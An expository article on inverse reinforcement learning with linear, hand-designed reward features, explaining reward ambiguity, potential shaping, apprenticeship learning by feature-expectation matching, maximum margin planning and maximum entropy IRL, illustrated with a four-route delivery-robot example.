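# Hand-designed reward features in inverse reinforcement learning

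## Reward features and the ambiguity they are meant to reduce

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. A learner observes an agent, such as a driver or a person steering a robot, and looks for a reward function under which the observed behaviour would have been a good way to act. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and some of them are absurd. To narrow the choice, designers often choose a short list of measurable quantities in advance, called reward features, such as minutes travelled or distance from the kerb. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, so the learner only has to find the weights.

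The assumption is about as old as the field. Abbeel and Ng (2004) used it in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to learn from demonstrations of driving, and Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) still call it a "popular modeling assumption" in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*.

### Decision processes and the inverse problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (for a delivery robot, its possible locations), a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything that happened earlier. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 two steps ahead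 is worth 0.81 now.

A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. Its value is the expected total discounted reward from following it, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. Reinforcement learning uses the reward to search for an optimal policy, whereas IRL searches for the reward, given the rest of the MDP and the behaviour of a demonstrator who acts optimally or nearly so.

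Highway driving is an example of a task whose reward is hard to write down. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane changes and many other things, and Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward for driving well. Copying the driver's actions would not work either, because the traffic is different each time. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a related reason from economics for inferring the reward. Predicting what agents will do after the environment changes requires knowing the rewards they face, and a record of their past behaviour is not enough.

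Cao and colleagues trace the problem back to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost by observing optimal control. Stuart Russell raised it for machine learning in 1998. The first full statement for MDPs came two years later from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, who characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Their result is a set of linear inequalities. Let R be the list of rewards, one per state, let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, let P_a be the matrix for an agent that takes action a everywhere, and let I be the identity matrix. The policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

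(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R is the vector of state values under π. Multiplying it by P_π − P_a gives, for each state, the expected value of the next state after the demonstrator's action minus the expected value after action a. If none of these differences is negative for any action a, the demonstrator could not have gained by departing from π.

### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

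If every entry of R is zero, the inequalities hold for any π, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that further observation never removes this solution, even across many environments, because an agent whose reward is always zero may behave in any way. Cao and colleagues mention a similar solution, which rewards whatever action the demonstrator took and gives nothing for the others. It fits the demonstrations perfectly but is useless. Such solutions also cause problems in practice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) warns that a solver may return a constant reward unless extra constraints or a suitable objective exclude it.

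Ng and Russell dealt with this ambiguity by choosing among the rewards that fit the behaviour. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), they preferred rewards under which the demonstrator's action beats the next best by a wide margin, and they penalised large rewards, which pushes the reward for most states to zero. These preferences are sensible, but they come from the analyst, since nothing in the behaviour supports a wide margin over a narrow one.

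Leaving out the silly rewards does not leave a single answer. Multiply R by a positive number, and every policy's value grows by the same factor. Add a constant c to the reward in every state, and every policy gains c/(1 − γ). Neither change alters which policy is best. For Amin and Singh, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) on four states are one set of incentives in different units. (The claim about constants needs a task that never ends. If the task stops at a goal, a bonus for every step favours slow policies.)

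A much larger family comes from potential shaping. Take any function h of the state and add γh(s') − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the first step adds γh(s₁) − h(s₀). The second step, after discounting, adds γ²h(s₂) − γh(s₁), so the two terms in h(s₁) cancel. The cancellation continues down the line and leaves −h(s₀). Every policy that starts from s₀ therefore loses the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays as it was, although the reward for individual steps may now look quite different. (An added constant is the case where h is itself constant.)

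Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved this for use in speeding up reinforcement learning with extra rewards. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper illustrate the danger of such rewards with a bicycle. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If a trainer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward and a move back total 2 − 1 = 1, so the bicycle gets the most reward by circling for ever. Randløv and Alstrøm had met this problem in practice, reporting in 1998 that their simulated bicycle drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Shaping with a potential that rises by 3 at each position towards the goal also subtracts 3 for every move back, so the bicycle no longer gains by circling.

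The freedom to choose h helps the trainer but makes the reward ambiguous to an observer. Since h can be any function, it leaves one free number for every state. Cao and colleagues obtain the same count for a demonstrator who chooses at random but favours better actions, so that the frequency of every action gives information about the reward. With n states and m actions per state, the reward has n × m unknowns. The policy supplies only n × (m − 1) independent values, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. Even an observer who knows the policy exactly is therefore left with n free unknowns. A demonstrator who always takes the single best action reveals less about the reward.

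Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, without further knowledge of the MDP, shaping and positive scaling are the only reward changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. However, an observer usually deals with a single MDP, where many other rewards can share an optimal policy.

### Four routes

For example, suppose a delivery robot must get from a depot to a customer, and a person shows it which of four routes to take. Route A takes 6 minutes and crosses no grass, B takes 3 minutes and crosses 4 units of grass, C takes 4 minutes and crosses 1 unit, and D takes 5 minutes and crosses 2. The person picks C. The last two columns give the reward of each route under two sets of penalties.

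| Route | Minutes | Grass | Charge 1 per minute, 1 per unit of grass | Charge 1 per minute, 0.5 per unit of grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | −7 | −5 |
| C | 4 | 1 | −5 | −4.5 |
| D | 5 | 2 | −7 | −6 |

Both charges make C the best route, so the demonstration cannot distinguish between them. But if route C were closed for repairs, the robot with the higher charge on grass would take A, while the other would take B across the lawn. The two charges are therefore not the same incentives in different units. Shaping cannot explain the difference either, because every route starts at the depot and ends at the customer, so without discounting, shaping adds the same amount to all four.

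Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, which a new experiment can remove. They distinguish it from representational unidentifiability, which covers the constant reward and the choice of scale and zero point. They prove that a learner who can freely choose the transition probabilities needs only a logarithmic number of environments to recover the reward up to scale and constant, but most learners cannot choose them freely. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat the remaining ambiguity as harmless if every reward compatible with the data leads to the same result in the intended use. By this criterion, the choice between the two penalties on grass matters only once C closes.

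### The reward as a weighted sum

The table already used features. A feature map φ turns a state, or a state and action, into a list of k numbers, and a linear reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

The numbers w are the reward weights. In the route example, k = 2, φ(C) = (4, 1), and the two sets of charges are w = (−1, −1) and w = (−1, −0.5). The feature span is the set of all rewards that some choice of w produces.

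Most rewards lie outside the span of the features. For example, no choice of weights gives a reward of 1 for route D and 0 for the others. Route A has 6 minutes and no grass, so it scores zero only if the weight on minutes is zero. Route B then scores zero only if the weight on grass is zero, and with both weights at zero D also scores zero. A reward that gives all four routes the same positive amount is outside the span too, so here the features rule out adding a constant. They do not rule out positive scaling or the all-zero reward, which is in every span (set w to zero). Whether they rule out shaping depends on whether any shaping term can be written with the features, which *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) expresses as a condition on matrix ranks.

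Ng and Russell were early users of linear rewards, apparently more to handle large state spaces than to reduce ambiguity. A table can list rewards for a finite set of states but not for an infinite one, so for infinite state spaces they approximated the reward by a weighted sum of features. They used the same form in the more realistic case where the observer has only a few recorded trajectories, and looked for weights under which the demonstrator did better than a growing set of alternative policies.

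The linear form also simplifies the value of a policy. Abbeel and Ng derive it in a few lines. Write E for the average over the trajectories that a policy π produces. Then

value of π = E[Σ γ^t R(s_t)]
= E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t)]
= w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)]
= w·μ(π).

The first step substitutes the linear reward, and the second moves w outside the average, which is valid because w is the same at every step. The remaining factor, μ(π), is the list of feature expectations, meaning the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. For example, one feature might be 1 on grass and 0 elsewhere. If a robot is on grass only at its first and third steps, then at γ = 0.9 that feature's total is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. On the four routes, the robot makes one choice and nothing is discounted, so μ for each route is its pair of numbers in the table.

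For a given reward in the span of the features, a policy's value depends only on its k feature expectations. A learner that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations therefore matches the demonstrator's performance under every such reward, without knowing w.

### What the list rules out

Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with four actions. A table with a separate reward for each state and action would have 65,536 entries. They instead divided the grid into 64 blocks of 16 by 16 cells and gave each block one feature, which is 1 inside the block and 0 elsewhere, so 64 weights describe the whole reward. This assumes that all 256 cells in a block have the same reward, so the model cannot represent a single bad cell in a good block. The assumption held in the experiment because Abbeel and Ng had generated the rewards that way.

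A shorter list of features needs less data because it leaves fewer unknowns. In the two-player games that Bergerault and colleagues study, the bound on the loss from using the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to d/√K, where d is the number of features and K the number of observations. A list one tenth as long therefore gets the same guarantee from a hundredth of the observations. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also states that a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify. Cao and colleagues, however, remark that replacing states with features helps in fitting a model but does not significantly change the problem. That seems wrong for the short lists that designers write, though it seems right for a list rich enough to tell all the states apart.

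A weighted sum can represent any reward given the right features, so it can fit human preferences even though they are surely not linear. Bergerault and colleagues note that any reward becomes linear if there is one indicator feature for each entry of the table (for an MDP, each state and action), equal to 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The weights are then the entries of the free table. If grass matters only after rain, the designer can add "grass crossed while wet" as another feature. The bias therefore comes wholly from the features the designer leaves out. Leaving features out also reduces the ambiguity, because a list that left nothing out would restore the full ambiguity of the table.

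Once the features are listed, the search for the reward splits into separate questions. One is which rewards in the span of the features fit the behaviour. Demonstrations provide direct evidence on this. If the person chose again with C closed, the choice would show which of the two penalties on grass is closer to the true one.

The true reward may not be in the span of the features. Abbeel and Ng write the general case as w·φ(s) + ε(s), where ε(s) is the part that no weighted sum of the features reproduces. If the robot's designer had listed only minutes, B would be the best route under any negative weight and A under any positive one. The person's choice of C would then fit only a weight of zero, and more demonstrations of C would not help.

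In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the features can be either hand-designed reward terms or pretrained representations, which are numbers that a model computes after training on other data. The mathematics of the weights is the same in both cases, but only hand-designed terms require a person to choose each quantity the reward may depend on.

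## Matching the demonstrator's feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng's learning method relies on the fact that policies with equal feature expectations have equal value under any reward that is linear in those features. The method estimates the demonstrator's feature expectations from recorded trajectories, then searches for a policy whose feature expectations are close to these. The search tries different reward weights only to find better policies, and it may finish without finding the demonstrator's own weights.

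### Why close features give close value

μ_E denotes the demonstrator's feature expectations (E for expert). To estimate them from m recorded trajectories, the learner adds up the discounted feature values along each trajectory and averages the m totals. Recordings are finite, so Abbeel and Ng cut each one after H steps, with H chosen so that γ^H = ε(1 − γ) for a small error ε. Their features lie between 0 and 1, so the cut removes at most γ^H/(1 − γ) = ε from any feature's total. At γ = 0.99, a feature's total can reach 100, and stopping after 459 steps leaves out less than 1.

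They also require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. This doesn't limit which behavior the reward can favor, because scaling all rewards down by the same factor doesn't change which policies are optimal.

Now suppose the learner has a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of μ_E. For any weights w of the permitted size,

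|value of π̃ − value of the demonstrator| = |w·μ(π̃) − w·μ_E|
= |w·(μ(π̃) − μ_E)|
≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The last line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The length of w is at most 1 because its absolute entries sum to at most 1. The proof uses no other fact about w, so it covers every reward in the feature span at once. It also doesn't require the demonstrator to be optimal, so a learner that matches a mediocre driver's feature expectations will perform about as well as that driver.

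### Searching for a matching policy

Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner is given the whole MDP except the reward, along with a reinforcement learning algorithm that returns an optimal policy for any reward. Their search starts from an arbitrary policy and then repeats three steps.

1. Among weights of length at most 1, find those under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t. In symbols, t is the maximum over w of the smallest value of w·(μ_E − μ(π_j)), where π_j runs over the policies found so far.
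2. If t ≤ ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for the reward w·φ(s), work out its feature expectations, and add it to the collection.

Without the limit on the length of w, doubling w would double the margin, so the first step would have no solution. The limit makes the step a quadratic program, whereas Ng and Russell's similar step needed only a linear one. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, solves the same problem to separate two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here one group contains only μ_E, and the other contains the feature expectations of the policies found so far.

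When the search stops, under any permitted weights, at least one of the policies found scores no more than ε below the demonstrator. This includes the true weights, but the learner doesn't know them, so it can't tell which policy is good enough. The designer can look through the policies and pick an acceptable one. Carathéodory's theorem reduces the number to inspect to at most k + 1.

The other method needs no human judgement. The learner finds the weighted average of the policies' feature expectations that is closest to μ_E and uses the weights as probabilities. At the start of each trajectory, it draws one policy at random with these probabilities and follows it to the end. The feature expectations of this mixed policy equal the weighted average, which is within ε of μ_E, so the proof above applies to the mixed policy.

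A mixed policy can match the demonstrator's average feature values without ever behaving like the demonstrator. A robot that takes route A with probability 0.6 and route B with probability 0.4 averages 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8 minutes and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 units of grass. Under a linear reward, it earns the same expected reward as a person who always spends 4.8 minutes and crosses 1.6 units, even though it drives over the lawn on some days and avoids it on others. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) sets a stricter target for cases where this difference matters. When the features are known but the weights are not, its learner must reproduce both the average and the spread of the demonstrator's total reward for any weights.

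### The projection method on the four routes

Abbeel and Ng also give a version that needs no optimisation package. It keeps one point μ̄, the feature expectations of a mixture of the policies found so far, and it sets the weights to w = μ_E − μ̄, the direction from that mixture to the demonstrator. Once reinforcement learning has returned a policy with feature expectations μ_new, the method moves μ̄ to the point nearest μ_E on the line through μ̄ and μ_new:

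μ̄ ← μ̄ + λ(μ_new − μ̄), with λ = (μ_new − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ_new − μ̄‖².

It stops when the distance from μ̄ to μ_E is at most ε.

In the route example, suppose the person demonstrates route C, so μ_E = (4, 1), and the search starts from route A, so μ̄ = (6, 0). Some of these values exceed 1, but dividing both features by 6 would bring them into range without changing any choice below. The first weights are (4, 1) − (6, 0) = (−2, 1).

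| Route | Minutes, grass | Reward under (−2, 1) | Reward under (−0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 0) | −12 | −4.8 |
| B | (3, 4) | −2 | −4.8 |
| C | (4, 1) | −7 | −3.8 |
| D | (5, 2) | −8 | −5.2 |

Under these weights the best route is B. The weight on grass has the wrong sign because the learner has so far compared C only with A, which crosses less grass. The step from A to B is (−3, 4) and the step from A to C is (−2, 1), so λ = (6 + 4)/25 = 0.4. The projected point is (6, 0) + 0.4 × (−3, 4) = (4.8, 1.6), the mixture of A and B described above. The next weights are (4, 1) − (4.8, 1.6) = (−0.8, −0.6). Both signs are now negative, and the best route is C.

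In the next round μ̄ reaches C, so the distance and the weights both fall to zero. The method therefore ends on the all-zero reward, under which every behaviour is optimal. This is harmless because the learner already has its policy by then, but it shows that the final weights need not resemble a preference.

The max-margin version takes the same steps here, apart from scaling the weights to length 1. The two versions can differ only once the learner has at least three policies to mix.

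### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after a number of rounds of order

k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε)).

The proof puts a lower bound on how much each round reduces d, the distance from μ̄ to μ_E. No feature's total can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so two vectors of feature expectations are at most √k/(1 − γ) apart. The new policy is optimal for the direction from μ̄ to μ_E, so its feature expectations lie at least as far in that direction as the demonstrator's. Together, these facts imply that each projection multiplies d by at most √(k/(k + (1 − γ)²d²)). The proportional reduction gets smaller as d falls, but it does not fall below a fixed minimum while d is above ε, which limits the number of rounds needed. The short proof assumes that some policy attains the estimated μ_E exactly. A longer version covers the case where sampling error makes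 this false.

Their second theorem concerns data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's policy is no more than ε worse than the demonstrator if the number of demonstrations satisfies

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

Half of the permitted error goes to the search and half to the estimate of μ_E. The estimate is within ε/2 overall if each of the k features is within ε/(2√k). Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that an average of m independent samples differs from the true mean by more than a given amount, and the bound falls exponentially in m. Adding the bounds for the k features gives the 2k inside the logarithm.

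Neither formula contains the number of states, so doubling the size of the map while keeping the same features doesn't change the number of demonstrations in the guarantee. That number grows slightly faster than in proportion to the number of features. For example, if the permitted error is a tenth of the largest possible value, so that ε(1 − γ) = 0.1, and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 6,600 demonstrations with 6 features and about 100,000 with 64. These are worst-case numbers, and the experiments below needed far fewer.

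The size of the map matters for computation instead, because every round solves a full reinforcement learning problem. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (Ambainis and Lim, 2025) keeps the linear reward and analyses the running time of each round. On an ordinary computer, this time grows with k + SA, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. The paper's quantum algorithm reduces this to √k + S√A, but its running time depends much more steeply on ε and 1 − γ. The paper also allows for an imperfect solver with error ε_RL. This changes ε² to ε² − ε_RL in the bound on the number of rounds, so the solver's error must be below ε². For example, matching the demonstrator to within 0.1 requires a solver error below 0.01.

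### The gridworld experiment

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on the 128 by 128 grid with 64 block features. Actions failed 30% of the time and moved the agent at random. Each block had a one in ten chance of carrying a reward, so usually only about six of the 64 weights were positive. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy. Over 40 runs with μ_E known exactly, the two versions converged at similar speeds, with the projection version slightly faster.

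They then varied the number of demonstrations and compared the method with three simple forms of imitation. The first copied the demonstrator's action in states that appeared in the demonstrations and acted at random elsewhere. The other two learned one rule for each block: one chose actions as often as the demonstrator had in that block, and the other always chose the demonstrator's most common action there. The inverse reinforcement learning method came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few trajectories, far fewer than the first imitation method needed. The block rules never came close with any amount of data, because one rule per block cannot express the optimal policy when the best direction toward a reward changes from cell to cell, even within a block that has a single reward weight.

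The experiment favours the method, since the true reward was a weighted sum of exactly these features, but it fairly illustrates when the method has an advantage. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states more generally that learning a reward is preferable to learning a policy directly when a short list of features describes the reward but the policy is hard to describe. Copying the actions is better when a simple formula gives the policy but no reward that is a weighted sum of the features produces it.

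Abbeel and Ng also ran a version in which they specified which blocks had non-zero rewards, but not how large the rewards were. It needed fewer demonstrations than the version with all 64 features. The designer's knowledge of which blocks mattered thus replaced some of the demonstrations, as the second theorem would suggest.

### Five driving styles

The second experiment used a simulated highway. The learner's car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than the rest of the traffic, and could steer into one of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Of the 15 features, five showed which lane or verge the car was in, and ten gave the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, with zero meaning a collision. One author demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, which gave 1,200 samples. The method ran for 30 rounds per style, and the experimenters then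 chose a policy by inspection.

The styles were "nice" (avoid collisions and prefer the right lane), "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible), "right lane nice" (leave the road only to avoid cars in the right lane), "right lane nasty" (drive off the road on the right and come back to hit cars) and "middle lane" (stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars). The table gives two of the features. The shares are feature expectations on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the proportion of driving time. The weights are the ones that produced the selected policy.

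| Style | Collision share, demonstrated | Collision share, learned | Collision weight | Right-lane share, demonstrated | Right-lane share, learned | Right-lane weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 | 0.5983 | 0.6041 | 0.0318 |
| Nasty | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 | 0.4700 | 0.5759 | 0.0576 |
| Right lane nice | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 | 0.7058 | 0.7447 | 0.0929 |
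| Right lane nasty | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 | 0.2908 | 0.2666 | 0.0590 |
| Middle lane | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.5099 |

Abbeel and Ng report that the learned policy resembled the demonstrated style in every case. They had no true reward to score it against, so they judged the resemblance by eye, using policies they had selected themselves. The numbers mostly support their judgement, though the match is loose in places. For example, the nasty driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent only 32% there.

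The weights look sensible too. The last two drivers in the table collided equally often, the first on purpose and the second through indifference, and their collision weights are 0.1079 and 0.0094. But the nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left one, and the learned weights for those lanes are nearly equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. Individual lane weights mean less than they seem to, because the five lane features always sum to one. Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory doesn't guarantee anything about the weights.

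### Behaviour in the same environment

The guarantee covers the learner's performance only in the MDP where the demonstrator acted. In the route example, suppose C closes and the robot keeps the weights (−0.8, −0.6), with which it found C. Routes A and B tie at −4.8, because the projection method chose weights at right angles to the line from A to B, and any such weights score the two routes equally. The weights therefore give the robot no reason to prefer either route. The two penalties on grass considered earlier, 1 and 0.5 per unit, now favor different routes, although the robot had perfectly matched a person with either penalty.

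The robot also cannot match the demonstrator's features, because no remaining route or mixture of routes has the features (4, 1). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise distinguishes imitation in the same environment, which depends on how closely the learner's trajectories resemble the demonstrator's, from transfer to a new environment, which requires the reward itself. Even in the original environment, the guarantee holds in full only when the reward lies in the span of the features. Abbeel and Ng state that otherwise the loss stays in proportion to the largest residual.

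This seems to me the main limit of the method, and a designer could easily miss it because the output includes a plausible list of weights.

### Maximum margin planning

Robots that cross open ground need a reward that works on new maps. Their perception software describes each cell of a map by features such as elevation, slope and vegetation, and their planner needs a cost for each cell. Engineers used to write the rule for converting features to costs by hand and adjust it until the robot moved as they wanted. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) learn this rule from paths a person marked on several maps, with different starting points and goals. The cost is again a weighted sum of the features.

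On each training map, the demonstrated path must score better than every alternative by some margin. The designer supplies a loss that measures how bad it is to take an alternative instead of the demonstrated path, for instance the number of cells on the alternative that the demonstrator did not visit. The higher an alternative's loss, the wider the margin must be. The method chooses the smallest weights that meet these requirements, but it penalizes violations rather than forbidding them, because there may be no weights that meet them all.

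To find the weights, the method adds a bonus to the reward of high-loss cells and runs an ordinary planner, which returns the wrong path that scores highest. It then shifts the weights by the difference between the demonstrated and planned paths' feature totals, shrinks the weights slightly, and repeats. As in the projection method, a gap in features sets the direction of the change.

The choice of loss can decide which route the robot takes on a new map, even when the demonstration stays the same. On the four routes, with C demonstrated, no violations allowed and a loss of 1 for each wrong route, the smallest weights are (−0.8, −0.6), the same as before. If the designer raises the loss of B to 2, the weights become (−1, −1), and the robot takes A when C closes. Raising the loss of A to 2 instead changes the weights to (−1.4, −0.8), and the robot takes B.

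Evidence for transfer therefore has to come from trials. Ratliff and colleagues trained a planner on features from a satellite image, once with a path that followed a road and once with a path that kept to the trees. On a separate part of the map, the planner followed the road after the first training and stayed among the trees after the second. With laser data from a helicopter, the planned paths often matched the teacher's on new ground, and where they differed they still kept to roads and away from buildings. A classifier that predicted the teacher's next step was right 70% to 85% of the time but produced poor paths, presumably because small errors add up over a long route. Costs learned from regions that a trainer had labelled by hand also did worse. Most of these results are pictures of a few maps, so they show that transfer can work but not how often.

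Ratliff and colleagues regard matching feature expectations as a strong requirement, because a learner that meets it is near-optimal for every linear cost at once. Their own method is designed only to reproduce the teacher's paths and makes no assumption about whether the teacher has a reward.

### What later work keeps of the linear assumption

Later work on apprenticeship learning often treats the problem as a game. One player picks a policy, and the other picks, from a permitted class, the cost function under which that policy does worst compared with the demonstrator. Syed and Schapire's multiplicative-weights method came out of this view. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, describe two common classes of cost function. One contains all weighted sums of known features, and the other contains only averages of known cost functions,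 with non-negative weights that sum to one. Both require someone to supply the features or cost functions first, which Junca and Leiva call a nontrivial task.

They replace the list of features with a guess at the whole cost function, one number for each state and action. Their method looks for a cost function that stays close to the guess and also makes the demonstrator look nearly optimal, with a parameter α balancing the two. The guess need not be accurate. Without features, however, the bounds again depend on the number of states. Their bound on the number of iterations grows with the cube of the number of states and the square of the number of actions. Each iteration is only a sampled update that takes little computation, whereas each round of Abbeel and Ng's method requires solving a whole MDP.

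Other work keeps the weighted sum in order to prove a result. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) assumes that the long-run value of any action, under any policy, is linear in some set of features. It also assumes that written critiques of two actions differ whenever the actions' features differ. An agent whose actions would receive similar critiques to the demonstrator's therefore has similar features too.

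In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) keep the reward as a weighted sum of features, but a neural network learns the features while the agent trains. As in the projection method, the weights point from the agent's feature expectations to the demonstrator's, but the agent's expectations come from its current policy instead of a mixture of earlier ones. They also update the policy gradually instead of solving a new reinforcement learning problem in every round. With one demonstration per task and no record of the demonstrator's actions, their agent's average score on simulated control tasks was 16% above that of competing methods. Their performance bound still requires the demonstrator's reward to lie in the span of the learned features. They concede that nobody can ensure this in general without privileged information,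 and they rely on the learned features being rich enough.

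## Maximum entropy: a probability model built from the features

Many policies can share the same feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng's method offers no reason to choose one over another. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) added a rule for choosing. The method still requires the learner to match the demonstrator's feature expectations, but it selects the most random probability distribution over trajectories that does so.

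Their companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), gives an example of a bad match. If a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, a model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and driving in circles on that trip to make up the difference. Such a model would predict the driver's next trip poorly.

### The least committed distribution

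Suppose the person demonstrating for the delivery robot varies the route, and the trips average 4 minutes and 1.9 units of grass. A distribution over the four routes has four probabilities, which must satisfy only three equations (one for each average and one making the probabilities sum to one), so infinitely many distributions fit. Here are three of them.

| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Entropy |
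|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never takes A | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 | 0.225 | 1.00 |
| Never takes D | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0 | 1.03 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.17 |

Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how random a distribution is. It is 0 when one route is certain and log 4 ≈ 1.39 when all four are equally likely. The first two rows each assign zero probability to one route, A or D, although the averages give no evidence that the route is never taken. The last row assigns both routes a positive probability.

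To find the distribution in general, write φ(τ) for the feature totals of a trajectory τ. The task is to maximise −Σ p(τ) log p(τ) subject to Σ p(τ)φ(τ) = μ_E and Σ p(τ) = 1. The standard technique multiplies each constraint by an unknown number, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adds the products to the entropy. Let w be the multipliers for the features and λ the one for the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to p(τ) to zero gives

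−log p(τ) − 1 + w·φ(τ) + λ = 0,

and therefore

p(τ) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·φ(τ')) over all trajectories τ'.

The reward weights are thus the Lagrange multipliers, one for each feature. A weight of zero means that the feature does not shift the route probabilities away from random choice. Picking among the four routes at random gives averages of 4.5 minutes and 1.75 units of grass, so a person with those averages gets weights of (0, 0).

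The features determine which statistics of the behaviour the model keeps. A person who never takes A, as in the first row, has the same feature averages as the others, so the model still predicts A on one trip in ten. The designer could correct this by adding a feature that equals 1 on route A and 0 elsewhere. The model gives equal probability to any two routes with equal feature totals, even if they differ in other ways.

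"Chance" here means chance over the available trajectories. If the map contained a second copy of B that crossed the lawn a metre further left, the formula would count both. With weights (−1, −0.5), the probability of taking one of them would be 0.46, instead of 0.30 for B alone. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, showed that the model describes an agent penalised for the states it visits and for departing from a uniformly random way of moving. They consider uniformly random movement a poor default for physical systems, which have their own way of moving when nobody controls them.

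Researchers also use the formula to describe human error. In the Boltzmann model, a person picks a trajectory with probability proportional to exp(β × its reward), so worse trajectories are possible but exponentially less likely. Transport economists use a similar model, the multinomial logit. As Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) explain in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, if a traveller adds an independent random error to each route's utility and takes the route with the highest total, the choice probabilities follow this formula, provided the errors have a type-I extreme value distribution. Real routes share roads, so their errors are not independent, and route-choice models often correct for the overlap.

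### Learning the weights

The learner chooses the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses this objective. Averaged over the demonstrations, the log-probability is

L(w) = w·μ_E − log Z(w).

The derivative of log Z(w) is Σ φ(τ) exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w), which is the average of φ(τ) under the model. The gradient of L is therefore

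observed features − expected features.

For example, suppose the current weights are (−1, −0.5).

| Route | Minutes, grass | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 0) | −6 | 0.0025 | 0.11 |
| B | (3, 4) | −5 | 0.0067 | 0.30 |
| C | (4, 1) | −4.5 | 0.0111 | 0.49 |
| D | (5, 2) | −6 | 0.0025 | 0.11 |

The expected features are about (4.03, 1.89). If the person demonstrated only C, the gradient is (4, 1) − (4.03, 1.89) = (−0.03, −0.89). The model predicts nearly the right number of minutes but too much grass, so the update makes the weight on grass more negative. A step of half the gradient changes the weights to about (−1.02, −0.94), which raises the probability of C to 0.61 and lowers that of B to 0.10.

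With a linear reward and deterministic outcomes, L has no separate local peaks where the search could get stuck. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that the loss is convex whenever a trajectory's reward is linear in the parameters. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so the model's features match the demonstrator's, and Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies here too.

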